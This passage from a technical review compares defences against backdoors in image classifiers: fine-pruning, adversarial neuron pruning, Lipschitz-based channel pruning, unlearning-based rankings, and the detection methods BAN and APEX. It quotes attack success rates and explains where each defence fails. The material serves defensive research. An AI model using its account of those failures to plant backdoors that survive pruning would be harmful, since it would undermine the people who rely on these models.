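| Input-aware, all-to-all | 1.36% | 32.36% | – | – |
| WaNet | – | – | 9.37% | 1.03% |
| Trojan | – | – | 99.99% | 86.43% |

Fine-pruning worked well against the standard corner patch in both studies, but several other attacks still often succeeded after it. Averaged over Wu and Wang's six attacks, it left an ASR of 21%, compared with 12% for fine-tuning alone, though it reduced clean accuracy less (2.0 points instead of 3.5). In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, the average ASR was 39% after fine-pruning and 36% after fine-tuning alone. On Tiny-ImageNet, it was 47% after fine-pruning and 56% after fine-tuning alone. If the quietest channels reliably contained the backdoor, removing them first should have given fine-pruning a large advantage over fine-tuning alone.

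The two studies contradict each other on the blended and clean-label triggers. Zheng and colleagues write that fine-pruning gave the best result against the clean-label attack, but their table lists a remaining ASR of 93.21%. The table's blended and clean-label entries may be swapped. If so, both studies would show fine-pruning working against the clean-label attack and failing against the blended one, and the average would stay the same. This is only a guess, because on Tiny-ImageNet fine-pruning failed against both, leaving 83% of the clean-label attack and 62% of the blended one.

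A remaining ASR of 65% for blended noise means the network could still detect the trigger after losing its quietest channels. The obvious explanation is that some of the channels carrying the attack were also active on clean images. Another is that ResNet-18, unlike AlexNet, has a shortcut in its last block that adds the block's input to the output of the last convolution, so a signal about the trigger can bypass the pruned channels unless the pruning also zeroes them after the addition.

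*Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (2024) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on clean data can bring back a backdoor that a defence has weakened. A high ASR after fine-pruning could therefore mean that the pruning missed the backdoor or that the fine-tuning restored it.

Shortcuts are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because fine-pruning has also failed on plain convolutional networks. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) included networks backdoored by ordinary poisoning as a comparison. After fine-pruning that reduced clean accuracy by 5%, these networks still had an ASR of 93% to 98% on CIFAR-10 and 69% to 80% on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers.

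This ranking can fail even when a backdoor depends on only a few channels. Nguyen and Tran pruned quiet channels from WaNet networks trained on four datasets, and at no point was clean accuracy considerably higher than the attack's success rate. In an appendix, they take this as evidence that WaNet has no small group of dominant backdoor neurons. But Wu and Wang used their own ranking to disable the backdoor in a WaNet network on CIFAR-10 with only three removals. Nguyen and Tran's curves show that the quietest channels were the wrong ones to remove, but not how many of the other channels the backdoor depended on.

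### The same sunglasses, trained differently

*On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (Veldanda and Garg, 2020) most directly challenges the idea that backdoor neurons are dormant on clean images. Siddharth Garg, who had also co-written *Fine-Pruning*, and Veldanda repeated the sunglasses attack with different training settings, such as the learning rate, batch size, initial weights and optimiser. They found a network whose backdoor neurons were also active on clean faces. Fine-pruning reduced its ASR only from 99.98% to 95.97%, whereas it had reduced the 2018 network's ASR to zero.

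Veldanda and Garg were looking for settings that would break the assumption, so their result shows that it can fail, but not how often. Because the sunglasses were the same, the trigger cannot be the sole cause. Anyone who reports that a trigger uses dormant channels should therefore say how the network was trained, and preferably repeat the test with several settings.

Of the nine attack set-ups they tested, fine-pruning brought the ASR below 20% in only one, a clean-label attack on handwritten digits. A Post-it trigger on German traffic signs still had an ASR of 99.69%. One face network had three triggers, each with its own target person:

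| Trigger | ASR before | ASR after fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Lipstick | 91.51% | 52.36% |
| Coloured eyebrows | 91.39% | 82.34% |
| Sunglasses | 100% | 0% |

The same procedure eliminated the sunglasses backdoor in this network but barely weakened the eyebrow backdoor. The channels that respond to the sunglasses may have been quieter on clean faces than those that respond to the eyebrows, or fine-tuning may have overwritten them more easily. Either way, a single answer about whether the network's backdoors are dormant would be misleading.

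### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent tests come mostly from researchers who are proposing new attacks and have an interest in showing that old defences fail. For convolutional networks, the results are mainly pruning curves, which test dormancy only indirectly. *Injection, Attack and Erasure* (2025) and *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) both report that fine-pruning couldn't reduce the ASR on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10 while preserving clean accuracy. In the 2026 experiments, the ASR stayed high over a wide range of pruning and fell clearly only when accuracy did too. Both attacks use machine unlearning, which makes a model forget chosen training data, to activate or erase the backdoor. That extra step may change which channels carry the backdoor, so the results may not apply to ordinary poisoning.

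The result of a pruning test also depends on how many channels it removes. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) uses a version of fine-pruning that removes the quietest 20% of channels from each selected later convolutional layer. In Liu and colleagues' networks, pruning 20% of the last layer would have been well within the first phase, when pruning had no effect on the attack. *Poison-then-Hide* also ranks channels by the average absolute value of the convolution's output. If that value is taken before the ReLU, a channel with strongly negative output will count as active even though the ReLU silences it. A failed defence under these settings is therefore weak evidence about whether the backdoor uses dormant channels.

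*Temporal Poisoning* (2026) provides a cleaner test, but on spiking neural networks, whose units communicate in discrete pulses. It pruned units in order of their firing rate on clean data, stopped when accuracy had fallen by 4 points, and did no fine-tuning. The ASR of its clean-label attack didn't change in three of the cases and fell by at most 28 points in the others, with large random variation in the biggest drops. The paper argues that because a clean-label attack doesn't directly modify the weights, the network has to learn the trigger with neurons that clean samples already use. But an ordinary BadNets attacker who only poisons data doesn't directly modify the weights either, so this can't be what makes clean-label attacks different.

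*Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (2025) argues that the assumption of separate backdoor neurons fails when an attack has more than one target, because the network must first recognise what the picture shows. Zheng and colleagues' result for all-to-all BadNets, with 67% of the attack left, fits this argument. However, pruning alone reduced the ASR of the 2018 speech attack from 77% to 13%, even though that attack had ten targets. A network could use busy channels to recognise the digit and a few quiet ones to detect the noise, so removing the quiet ones would stop the attack.

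*DF-LoGiT* (2026) ranks backdoor neurons by their activity in a vision transformer rather than a convolutional network. The attackers wrote the backdoor into the weights by hand. When they ordered the 1,536 neurons in each layer from least to most active on clean images, the two neurons that acted as gates for the attack ranked 1,535th and 1,523rd in their layers. Pruning the quietest neurons first reached its accuracy limit after removing 3.49% of the neurons, well before reaching either gate.

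## Perturbing neurons and measuring sensitivity in the weights

A backdoor in highly active channels survives any method that removes the least active channels first. Wu and Wang therefore rank channels by how easily a small change to their parameters makes the network fail. Zheng and colleagues rank them by how much each channel's output could change when the image changes, which can be calculated from the weights alone, without any images. Neither method requires knowing the trigger.

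### Reaching the target class without the trigger

Wu and Wang multiply a neuron's weights by 1 + δ and its bias by 1 + ξ, where δ and ξ are small numbers that can differ from one neuron to the next. The neuron's output becomes

h = φ((1 + δ) w·x + (1 + ξ) b)

where x is the input from the previous layer, w the weights, b the bias and φ the activation function. Both δ and ξ must stay between −ε and ε. The limit ε is called the budget, and a budget of 0.4 allows factors from 0.6 to 1.4. In layers with batch normalization, the factors apply to the scale and shift instead.

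The next step is to find the factors that do the most damage on clean images:

max over δ, ξ of L((1 + δ) ⊙ w, (1 + ξ) ⊙ b)

L is the classification loss, which grows as the network assigns less probability to the correct class. The operator ⊙ multiplies all of a neuron's weights by that neuron's factor. Wu and Wang start the factors at random values, move each one by 0.001 in the direction that raises the loss, bring any factor that exceeds the budget back within it, and repeat this 300 times.

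They did this to three ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10: one clean, one with a BadNets backdoor and one with an input-aware backdoor. At the same budget, the backdoored networks always made more errors than the clean one. Most of their wrong answers were "plane", the target class, although none of the images contained a trigger. The search only raises the loss and doesn't aim at any class, so pushing these networks towards "plane" must have been the easiest way to make them fail. The clean network's errors also favoured certain classes, such as "cat", but much less strongly.

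Class imbalance can't account for the drift to the target class, even though BadNets poisoning leaves far more training images labelled "plane" than any other class. To test this, Wu and Wang trained another clean network on a set with the same imbalance, using extra pictures of real planes in place of the mislabelled ones. Its error rate was almost the same as the ordinary clean network's. A network with the sinusoidal clean-label backdoor, which leaves the classes balanced, also drifted to the target class.

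Wu and Wang's explanation is that a backdoor channel is dormant on clean images and the perturbation activates it. Suppose a channel's weighted input is −3 and its bias is +2. The sum is −1, so ReLU outputs zero. With a budget of 0.4, the search can shrink the weighted input to −1.8 and raise the bias to +2.8, and the channel then outputs 1. If the bias is −2 instead, the search can raise the sum only to −1.8 − 1.2 = −3, and the channel still outputs zero unless changes in earlier layers alter its input. So the perturbation can activate some dormant channels but not all. It can also strengthen a channel that is already active, so the method could still work on the networks in which Veldanda and Garg found backdoor neurons that were active on clean images.

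This experiment comes close to showing that some channels are enough to produce the target class, but it changes every neuron in the network at once. The search adjusts two factors for each of the 4,810 neurons, or nearly 10,000 numbers. The network could predict "plane" after a large change to five channels or a slight change to a thousand.

### Learning which channels to remove

To turn this sensitivity into a repair, which they call Adversarial Neuron Pruning, Wu and Wang give each neuron a mask m between 0 and 1 that multiplies its weights. They then look for the masks that solve

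min over m of [ α L(m ⊙ w, b) + (1 − α) max over δ, ξ of L((m + δ) ⊙ w, (1 + ξ) ⊙ b) ]

The first term is the masked network's loss on clean images, which keeps the masks high for channels that ordinary classification needs. The second term is its loss under the worst perturbation within the budget, which lowers the masks of channels that a perturbation can exploit. The number α balances the two terms, and at its default of 0.2, the perturbed loss has four times the weight of the clean loss.

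A channel that serves only the backdoor contributes little to clean classification, so lowering its mask reduces the second term while hardly affecting the first. With a mask of 1 and a budget of 0.4, the perturbation can scale the channel's weights by anything from 0.6 to 1.4. With a mask of 0, the range is −0.4 to 0.4, so the perturbation can do much less damage. A channel that recognises wings may be just as sensitive, but lowering its mask would raise the first term because the network would become worse at recognising planes.

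The procedure starts with every mask at 1 and repeats the following steps 2,000 times:

1. Take 128 images from a small clean set (500 images in the main experiments).
2. Choose random perturbations within the budget, then move each by ε in the direction that raises the loss and clip it to the budget.
3. Adjust the masks to lower the combined loss, keeping them between 0 and 1.

At the end, Wu and Wang prune every neuron whose mask is below 0.2 and restore the others to full strength. They do no fine-tuning, so any fall in the ASR must come from the pruning. This makes the counts easier to interpret than those from fine-pruning, where later training also changes the remaining weights.

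Wu and Wang also ran the procedure on a BadNets network with α set to 1, which removes the perturbation term. The ASR stayed high throughout the optimisation, and no mask came close to zero. When they pruned the neurons with the smallest masks anyway, the ASR became low after about 5% of the network, or 240 neurons, much as it did with the perturbation term, but this time clean accuracy also fell sharply. Pruning by almost any ranking that puts the backdoor channels somewhat ahead of the average will eventually stop the attack, so a low ASR alone is weak evidence that a method has located the backdoor.

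### Which channels matter more than how many

Wu and Wang report how many neurons they removed for the blended trigger. They varied the budget and the number of steps used to find the worst perturbation. Before pruning, the attack success rate was 100% and clean accuracy was 94.82%.

| Budget | Steps | Neurons removed | Share of 4,810 | ASR afterwards | Clean accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
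| 0.1 | 1 | 159 | 3.3% | 65.19% | 93.62% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 188 | 3.9% | 13.40% | 93.07% |
| 0.1 | 5 | 235 | 4.9% | 1.06% | 92.95% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 259 | 5.4% | 0.90% | 92.72% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 233 | 4.8% | 0.46% | 93.44% |
| 0.4 | 2 | 239 | 5.0% | 1.30% | 94.07% |
| 0.4 | 5 | 281 | 5.8% | 5.30% | 93.57% |
| 0.4 | 10 | 296 | 6.2% | 31.34% | 94.28% |

At the small budget, removing more neurons weakened the attack. The relationship reversed at the large budget, where removing 233 neurons almost eliminated the attack but removing 296 left nearly a third of it. The small-budget result alone is therefore not enough to conclude that the backdoor takes up about 5% of the network. Unless some of the extra removals strengthened the backdoor, the set of 296 must have missed neurons that the set of 233 included. Removing the larger set also reduced clean accuracy less, so many of its neurons probably contributed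 little to either task.

Wu and Wang's explanation is that a large budget makes many neurons sensitive, and a longer search then flags so many neurons that it can no longer separate the backdoor ones from the rest. At the small budget, a single step is too weak to distinguish them, and extra steps help. The choice of neurons to prune therefore matters more than the number pruned. Each row comes from a separate optimisation with its own masks, so the 188 neurons in the second row aren't simply the 159 in the first plus 29 more, and the drop from 65.19% to 13.40% doesn't mean that 29 extra neurons carried most of the backdoor.

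All eight counts are upper bounds at best, because the method removes every neuron below a threshold and doesn't restore any to test whether the attack returns. For example, when the method searched the whole network of the small digit classifier described earlier, it removed eight units, although removing two convolutional channels was enough. Those two channels were available to the wider search, so it removed at least six more units than the repair required.

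A digit classifier without convolutional layers took far more pruning. Wu and Wang built it from five fully connected layers with 2,000 neurons in total and used the same square trigger. The method removed 560 neurons, or 28%, to bring the ASR from 100% to 1.93%, and clean accuracy fell from 98.08% to 93.86%. The backdoor may be spread across more neurons when no convolutional channels can detect the square wherever it appears. The loss of accuracy suggests that the method may also separate the two kinds of neuron poorly in such a network.

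Other researchers have not always reproduced the method's success. In *BAN*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran it with the original default settings on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10. Against the blended trigger, it left an ASR of 97.24%, where Wu and Wang had reported 0.46%. The two attacks had the same blend strength and the same 5% poisoning rate, though the noise patterns differed. Zheng and colleagues, who tuned the pruning threshold for each attack, got 5.03% with a poisoning rate of 10%. A threshold that finds the right channels in one network can evidently miss them in another trained under similar conditions.

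### Sensitive channels that have nothing to do with the backdoor

Some channels would be sensitive even without a backdoor. In Wu and Wang's first experiment, the clean network also made more errors as the budget grew, though its errors increased more slowly than those of the backdoored networks. A defender who ran the method on a clean network would therefore still get a list of its most sensitive channels, and might well prune some of them.

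Longer optimisation seems to add such channels to the list. Wu and Wang stopped the mask search on a BadNets network after 20, 100, 400 or 2,000 iterations and then pruned neurons in order from the smallest mask. After 20 iterations, removing 4% of the neurons, or about 192, reduced the ASR to 6.28%, though clean accuracy fell to 86.65%. After 2,000 iterations, they had to prune about one percentage point more of the network, or roughly 48 more neurons, to weaken the attack as much as after shorter runs. They suspect these are sensitive neurons unrelated to the backdoor, whose masks become small only late in the search.

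If Wu and Wang are right, the share of the network that a defender must prune depends partly on how long the optimiser runs, even though the backdoor is the same after 100 iterations as after 2,000. But they didn't test this suspicion directly, for example by pruning only the neurons that entered the list late and checking that the attack survived. Longer runs also preserved clean accuracy better, so the extra iterations did improve the ranking in that respect.

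### A sensitivity score from the weights alone

Zheng and colleagues start from the fact that a trigger is a small change to the picture with a large effect on the answer. Somewhere in the network, channels must amplify that change. The usual measure of amplification is the Lipschitz constant of a function g, which is the smallest number K for which

‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ K ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and x′. The double bars measure the length of a difference, as in the formula for TAC. If K is 5, then changing the input by a distance of 1 can never change the output by more than 5.

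Calculating the exact constant for a channel deep in a network is difficult, but there is a simple upper bound. The most a channel can react is the most its own filter can amplify, multiplied by the most that each earlier layer can amplify:

K_k ≤ ‖w_k‖ × σ(W⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾) × … × σ(W⁽¹⁾)

Here w_k holds the weights of channel k in layer l, and σ(W) is the spectral norm of a layer's weight matrix, the largest factor by which that layer can stretch any input. The ReLUs between layers add no term because ReLU never increases the distance between two values.

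A channel with only two weights, 3 and 4, has a weight vector of length √(9 + 16) = 5. An input change of length 1 moves its output by at most 5, which happens when the change is in the direction (0.6, 0.8). If two earlier layers can stretch their inputs by factors of at most 2 and 3, the bound for this channel is 5 × 2 × 3 = 30. A neighbouring channel with weights 0.6 and 0.8 has a bound of 1 × 2 × 3 = 6. Both channels share the factors 2 and 3, so ranking them within the layer requires only the lengths of their weight vectors, 5 and 1. This makes the method very fast, and it took 2.87 seconds on an ordinary processor.

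Zheng and colleagues score each channel by rearranging its weights into a matrix, with a row for every input channel and a column for every position in the filter, and taking the matrix's spectral norm. This is an approximation, because the exact matrix for a sliding filter is much larger. Before computing the score, they merge batch normalization into the weights. Since batch normalization divides by the channel's recorded standard deviation, a channel that hardly varied during training gets a higher score than one with the same weights that varied a lot. This could help expose dormant backdoor channels, but it could also raise the scores of harmless channels that vary little.

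The evidence that high-scoring channels respond to the trigger is the scatter plot mentioned earlier, of the score against TAC in one BadNets network. The two rise together, and most channels with extremely high TAC also have abnormally high scores. Zheng and colleagues call the correlation strong but don't give a coefficient. They also don't show the plot for a blended or warped trigger, although pruning by the score worked against those attacks.

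A high score only means that some change to the picture might move the channel a long way. That change need not be the trigger, and it may not be one that the earlier layers can produce. The bound assumes that every layer receives its worst-case input at the same time, which rarely happens. An appendix to *BAN* adds that Zheng and colleagues don't thoroughly discuss how a channel's constant relates to the whole network's. This matters because the score, like TAC, ignores how strongly later layers use the channel.

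Zheng and colleagues argue that their score comes closer to the essence of a backdoor than Wu and Wang's because it measures how channels react to the input. That argument is reasonable for finding channels that respond to a trigger, but Wu and Wang's score is more relevant for finding the channels that the attack needs, because it measures how changing a channel affects the classifier's answer.

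### How many channels the cut removes

The pruning rule, Channel Lipschitzness Pruning, uses the same kind of threshold as batch-norm pruning. In each layer, it removes every channel with a score above μ + u·s, where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the layer's scores. Zheng and colleagues set u to 3 for CIFAR-10 and 5 for Tiny-ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, pruning reduced the average ASR over seven attacks from 98.72% to 2.81% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.67 percentage points.

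They don't report how many channels they removed, but the rule limits the number. If the scores followed a normal distribution, a cut at u = 3 would remove about 0.7 channels on average from a layer of 512, so a layer without outliers would often lose one channel or none. It would remove more if the scores had a longer upper tail. For any distribution, at most a fraction 1/(1 + u²) of the values can lie u standard deviations or more above the mean. For u = 3, this is 10%, or 51 of 512 channels. The rule therefore removes at most about 480 of a ResNet-18's 4,800 convolutional channels, and the small loss of accuracy suggests that it removes far fewer.

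By the same arithmetic, the rule can miss a backdoor that occupies too many channels in a layer. If six backdoor channels in a layer of 64 share one high score and the other 58 share one low score, the six are √(58/6) ≈ 3.1 standard deviations above the mean, and the rule removes them all. With seven backdoor channels, the distance falls to √(57/7) ≈ 2.9, and the rule removes none, because the extra channel has raised both the mean and the standard deviation. A rule with u = 3 can only succeed if the backdoor's outliers make up a small part of each layer, so it can't be an unbiased test of whether they do.

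The assumption seems to hold fairly well for common attacks. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines 12 of them and finds prominent backdoor neurons, but also indicates that such concentration isn't inevitable. The cut between backdoor channels and the rest may still be somewhat arbitrary. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024), a survey that also evaluates pruning methods, notes a case in which the filters did not form two distinct clusters and concludes that pruning may not be the best strategy there. Without a gap in the scores, moving u slightly changes the count, and the network provides no basis for choosing one value of u over another.

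As Zheng and colleagues gradually lowered u, the ASR dropped quickly to nearly zero, and clean accuracy began to fall only later. This supports the idea that the backdoor channels have some of the highest scores. For the blended trigger, values of u between 3 and 5 gave similar results. The clean-label attack had the narrowest gap between the value of u where the attack failed and the value where accuracy suffered. They suggest that this attack's channels have less unusual scores.

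As u approached zero, the ASR for some attacks rose back to 100%, though the backdoor had not returned. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the removal of nearly all the channels, although a cut at the mean would remove only about half of each layer if the scores were symmetric. Losing half of every layer is more than enough to ruin the network. A ruined network may give the same answer to every picture. If that answer is the target class, "plane", every triggered truck counts as a successful attack. If it is "frog", the ASR is 0% and the repair looks perfect. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 would be 10% in both cases, so an ASR after heavy pruning can't be interpreted without it.

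### Telling backdoored networks from clean ones

*BAN* puts the sensitivity that Wu and Wang found to a different use, deciding whether a network has a backdoor. It applies the same kind of worst-case perturbation to the neurons and checks whether the network then assigns a disproportionate number of clean images to one class. The method assumes that perturbing ordinary neurons spreads the errors evenly over all classes, while perturbing backdoor neurons sends them to the target class. But Wu and Wang's clean network gave certain wrong answers more often than others, which suggests that the errors aren't always so even.

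The perturbation alone gave results that varied a lot from one search to the next. Xu, Liu and their colleagues suspected the random starting values and added a second step to make the contrast more reliable. It uses the features that enter the final classification layer, which in a ResNet-18 are 512 maps of 4 by 4 values, or 8,192 numbers. A mask m, with a value between 0 and 1 for each number, divides these features into two parts by minimising

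L(features × m) − L(features × (1 − m)) + λ × (sum of m)

The first two terms reward a mask that keeps the features the network needs for correct answers and excludes those that lead to wrong ones. The last term keeps the mask small, because otherwise it would keep every feature. The method then perturbs the neurons and computes predictions from the excluded features alone, using the network's final layer.

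With 500 clean images, the method flagged 290 of 300 backdoored networks and none of 60 clean ones. The networks were trained on CIFAR-10 and covered three architectures and five attacks. The contrast also appeared in a small network without convolutional layers. The method sent 3,607 of 5,000 clean images to the target class when this network had a BadNets backdoor, and 419 when it had none. An even spread across the ten classes would have put 500 there.

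The size of the mask could be read as another count of the units behind a backdoor. The table gives the sizes for individual ResNet-18 networks. The attack in the last row, Bpp, slightly reduces the number of colours in the picture.

| Attack | Sum of the mask, out of 8,192 | Left behind | Loss using only what is left behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 2,259 | 5,933 (72%) | 0.26 |
| Blended | 2,085 | 6,107 (75%) | 0.20 |
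| WaNet | 7,401 | 791 (10%) | 2.34 |
| Input-aware | 7,899 | 293 (4%) | 2.25 |
| Bpp | 7,148 | 1,044 (13%) | 2.80 |

*BAN* treats the last column as a measure of how prominent the backdoor features are. By that measure, the backdoor is prominent in the last three networks and weak in the first two, where the left-behind features still classify most pictures correctly. A network that gives each of ten classes equal probability has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.30. The left-behind features of the WaNet and input-aware networks have losses close to that, so they may contain too little information to classify anything. Their losses therefore don't establish that WaNet's backdoor occupies 10% of the features and the input-aware one 4%. Only Bpp's loss is clearly higher than 2.30, as one would expect of features that point to a wrong class.

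The mask size also depends heavily on λ, which the researchers chose. In one CIFAR-10 example, raising λ from 0.7 to 0.8 cut the sum from 7,898 to 597, which moved the supposed share of backdoor features from 4% to 93%. The experiments used 0.75, halfway between the two. So the mask helps to detect a backdoor, but it doesn't measure how large the backdoor is.

In 2026, researchers found a similar contrast with random noise, without searching for the worst perturbation. Ren, Luo and Li (2026), in *APEX*, leave the weights alone and add normally distributed noise of strength σ to the output of every activation function. They show mathematically that the final activations of such a network have the form

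σv + r(x; σ)

where v depends on the noise and the weights but not on the picture x, and r, which does depend on the picture, stays below a fixed limit however strong the noise becomes. Suppose the part of a class's score that comes from the picture can never exceed 20. If the noise contributes 3σ, the picture can easily decide the answer at σ = 1 but hardly matters at σ = 100. What remains is the network's own preference among the classes.

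Ren and colleagues found that this preference was concentrated on the target class in backdoored networks, while clean networks' predictions were spread more widely across classes. They report that the difference is hard to see with noise in the input or the weights. Wu and Wang saw it after changing the parameters, but they had searched for the most harmful changes. With random noise, the result can't come from an optimiser finding an obscure combination of changes. But the noise still reaches every channel in every layer, so a strong preference for "plane" could come from a few channels with large weights or from hundreds that each contribute slightly.

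## How far different rankings pick the same channels

Each of the rankings described so far has been used to disable some backdoors. If they all put the same channels first, that would be good evidence that those channels carry the backdoor. If they don't, either some rankings succeed partly by luck or there is more than one way to break the attack.

### Measuring the overlap

The usual comparison takes the K% of channels with the highest TAC and computes what share of them are also in the top K% of another ranking. Lin, Liu and colleagues call this share the coverage ratio in *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities*. In a layer of 100 channels with K set to 10, a ranking whose top ten includes six of the ten highest-TAC channels has a coverage ratio of 60%.

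A random order recovers K% of the channels on average, or 10% at K = 10 and 60% at K = 60. The overlap between rankings is therefore very informative only when K is small.

A ranking can cover more of the high-TAC channels than another and still be worse at finding the ones that carry the attack. Suppose only three of the ten high-TAC channels carry it. A ranking that picks those three and seven others at random covers about 35% of the ten on average. A ranking that misses the three but picks the other seven covers 70%, yet pruning its choices leaves the attack intact.

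Papers also define TAC differently. Zheng and colleagues measure the length of the change in a channel's map. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) averages the signed difference in activity, so a channel that the trigger suppresses gets a negative score. In the four-channel toy layer used earlier to explain TAC, the first definition ranks channels 1 and 3 highest and the second ranks channels 1 and 2 highest, so two versions of the reference would agree on only half their choices.

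### Rankings based on unlearning

Unlearning is training in reverse. It adjusts the weights to raise the loss on chosen images until the network does no better than guessing.

In *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023) unlearn 500 clean images. A backdoored network treated this way tends to assign all of them to the target class, which echoes what Wu and Wang saw when they perturbed neurons. The next step freezes the unlearned weights θ̂, gives every filter a mask m that starts at 1, and adjusts only the masks to recover accuracy on the same images:

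min over m of L(m ⊙ θ̂), with every mask between 0 and 1

The defender then returns to the original network and prunes the filters with the lowest mask values. Adjusting the masks without unlearning first left the ASR of BadNets at 100%. Pruning without the recovery step reduced the ASR to zero but cut clean accuracy to 40.5%.

Li, Lyu and colleagues believe that the recovery step repurposes backdoor neurons to make up for lost clean features. A simpler explanation is that the masks can't rise above 1, so recovery can only weaken filters, and when a network classifies every image as a plane, it helps most to weaken the filters that push images towards "plane".

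Lin and colleagues keep the unlearning and skip the recovery. They score each channel by how far its weights moved:

NWC_k = Σ |θ̂_ki − θ_ki|

where θ_ki is weight i of channel k before unlearning and θ̂_ki the same weight afterwards. NWC stands for neuron weight change. If a channel's two weights go from (3, 4) to (2, 6), its score is 1 + 2 = 3. The sum has more terms for a filter with more weights, so in a ranking across the whole network it may favour later layers, where filters are larger.

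To justify this ranking, Lin and colleagues also unlearned triggered images, which requires the trigger. The channels whose weights changed most were largely the same as when they unlearned clean images. Clean unlearning made these channels more active on triggered images, while unlearning triggered images made them less active. When they used neuron weight change (NWC) instead of clean activity to choose which channels fine-pruning removes, the attack success rate (ASR) fell further for most of eight attacks, with little effect on clean accuracy.

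The two papers disagree about what unlearning does. According to Li, Lyu and colleagues, it erases clean neurons and largely preserves backdoor ones, so a defender who skipped the recovery step should prune the channels that changed least. Lin and colleagues target the channels that changed most. Lin and colleagues have better evidence because they measured the changes channel by channel, whereas the other claim rests mainly on feature maps averaged over all channels. But the channels that change most also serve ordinary classification. In a BadNets network, zeroing whole channels until the ASR was almost zero left a clean accuracy of 69.53%, compared with 80.94% when only the most-changed weights within such channels were zeroed.

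### Large weights that clean images don't need

Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, start from weight decay, a standard part of training that shrinks weights unless they help to lower the loss. A channel with large weights therefore probably helps to lower the loss. If removing it hardly changes how the network classifies clean images, it may be contributing to the backdoor.

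To check this, they removed filters one at a time from backdoored ResNet-18 networks and recorded how much the loss rose on clean images and on triggered ones. Most backdoor filters had larger weights than clean filters whose removal raised the clean loss equally. Removing some filters raised both losses, so those filters served both tasks. However, attacks such as LIRA, which learns a faint trigger during training, and DFST, which changes the style of the picture, can produce backdoor filters with small weights.

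Their pruning method therefore shrinks the weights of clean neurons by unlearning, searches for large-weight filters that are not needed for accuracy, and protects the filters that matter most for accuracy.

### What the counts say about the rankings

Li, Lyu and colleagues report how many of the roughly 4,800 filters in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 were removed by their own method and by Wu and Wang's perturbation method. Li, Jiang and Yi always removed 30 filters from their own networks, which had the same design. Feature collision (FC) is an attack that makes poisoned images resemble another class in the network's internal features.

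| Attack | Perturbation: removed | ASR left | Unlearn and recover: removed | ASR left | Magnitude: ASR left after removing 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 94 | 0.53% | 41 | 0.20% | 0.47% |
| Blended | 42 | 0.50% | 28 | 0.33% | 0.87% |
| Sinusoidal | 88 | 1.19% | 73 | 0.43% | 1.32% |
| Input-aware | 69 | 9.20% | 59 | 15.24% | 0.48% |
| Clean-label, patches | 135 | 15.20% | 103 | 8.87% | 0.62% |
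| WaNet | 126 | 13.14% | 92 | 10.98% | 3.64% |
| LIRA | 158 | 20.25% | 112 | 13.51% | 9.72% |
| DFST | 165 | 10.80% | 83 | 4.61% | 20.40% |
| FC | 199 | 74.75% | 155 | 1.80% | 1.87% |

Li, Lyu and colleagues conclude that complex attacks such as WaNet and FC create more backdoor neurons. The last column casts doubt on this, because for FC, 30 well-chosen filters had about the same effect as their 155. Their pruning rule also removes filters until clean accuracy has dropped by about 2 percentage points, so the count depends partly on how much accuracy loss the defender accepts.

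The order of removal is more informative. In one BadNets network, removing the first 11 filters on the unlearning list, those with the lowest masks, left an ASR of 95.5%. Removing 23 left 81%, and removing 41 left 0.2%. In another ResNet-18, pruning by Zheng and colleagues' entropy ranking disabled BadNets after two removals. If the two networks are alike, most of the first 23 filters on the unlearning list don't carry the backdoor.

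NWC gives no comparable count. By default, Lin and colleagues take the top 15% of channels and set to zero the 70% of that group's weights that changed most. After fine-tuning, ASR was low whether they took 1% of the channels or 90%, so the 15% default works but doesn't estimate the backdoor's size.

### Reconstructing TAC without the trigger

Iwahana and colleagues try to recover the reference itself. They look only at the features that enter the final classification layer, normally 512 numbers in a ResNet-18, one per channel. A defender who knew how the trigger shifts these numbers would need only the final layer's weights to predict the network's output for a triggered picture.

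For each class k, they look for the smallest shift s that would move every clean image in a reference set into class k:

minimise ½‖s‖² subject to (w_k − w_j)·(x_i + s) ≥ 0 for every other class j and every image i

Here x_i holds the features of image i, and w_k and w_j are the final layer's weights for classes k and j. The constraint requires class k to score at least as high as class j, though the formula leaves out the layer's bias terms. With 2,500 reference images and ten classes, there are 22,500 constraints for each k, but only the tightest one matters for each j, which leaves nine constraints.

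Suppose there are two channels and one competing class, w_plane − w_truck is (3, 4), and the truck image furthest from being classified as a plane falls short by 10 points. The shortest shift that closes the gap is (1.2, 1.6), which points in the same direction as the weight difference and adds 3 × 1.2 + 4 × 1.6 = 10 points. In general, the solution is a sum of the differences w_k − w_j, each multiplied by a number that is zero or positive. A channel therefore ranks high when the final layer gives it much more weight for class k than for the competing classes.

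The sign of a backdoor is that the target class needs an unusually small shift. The existence of a shift that produces class k isn't enough, because clean networks have such shifts too. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, the target's shift was 2.35 standard deviations shorter than the average over the ten classes, while the next shortest was only 0.44 standard deviations below average. In a clean network, the shortest shift was 1.48 standard deviations below average. The method identified the target class for all six attacks on all three datasets.

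The shift for the target class correlated well with the true TAC in a plot for CIFAR-10. Iwahana and colleagues argue that this is because a trigger is a small change to the picture and must therefore cause a small change in the features. This argument is weaker than the plot, because Zheng and colleagues built their sensitivity score on the opposite idea, that a backdoor amplifies small changes. A better explanation may be that training pushes triggered features towards the target class, in a direction defined by the final layer's weights.

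### Who agrees with TAC

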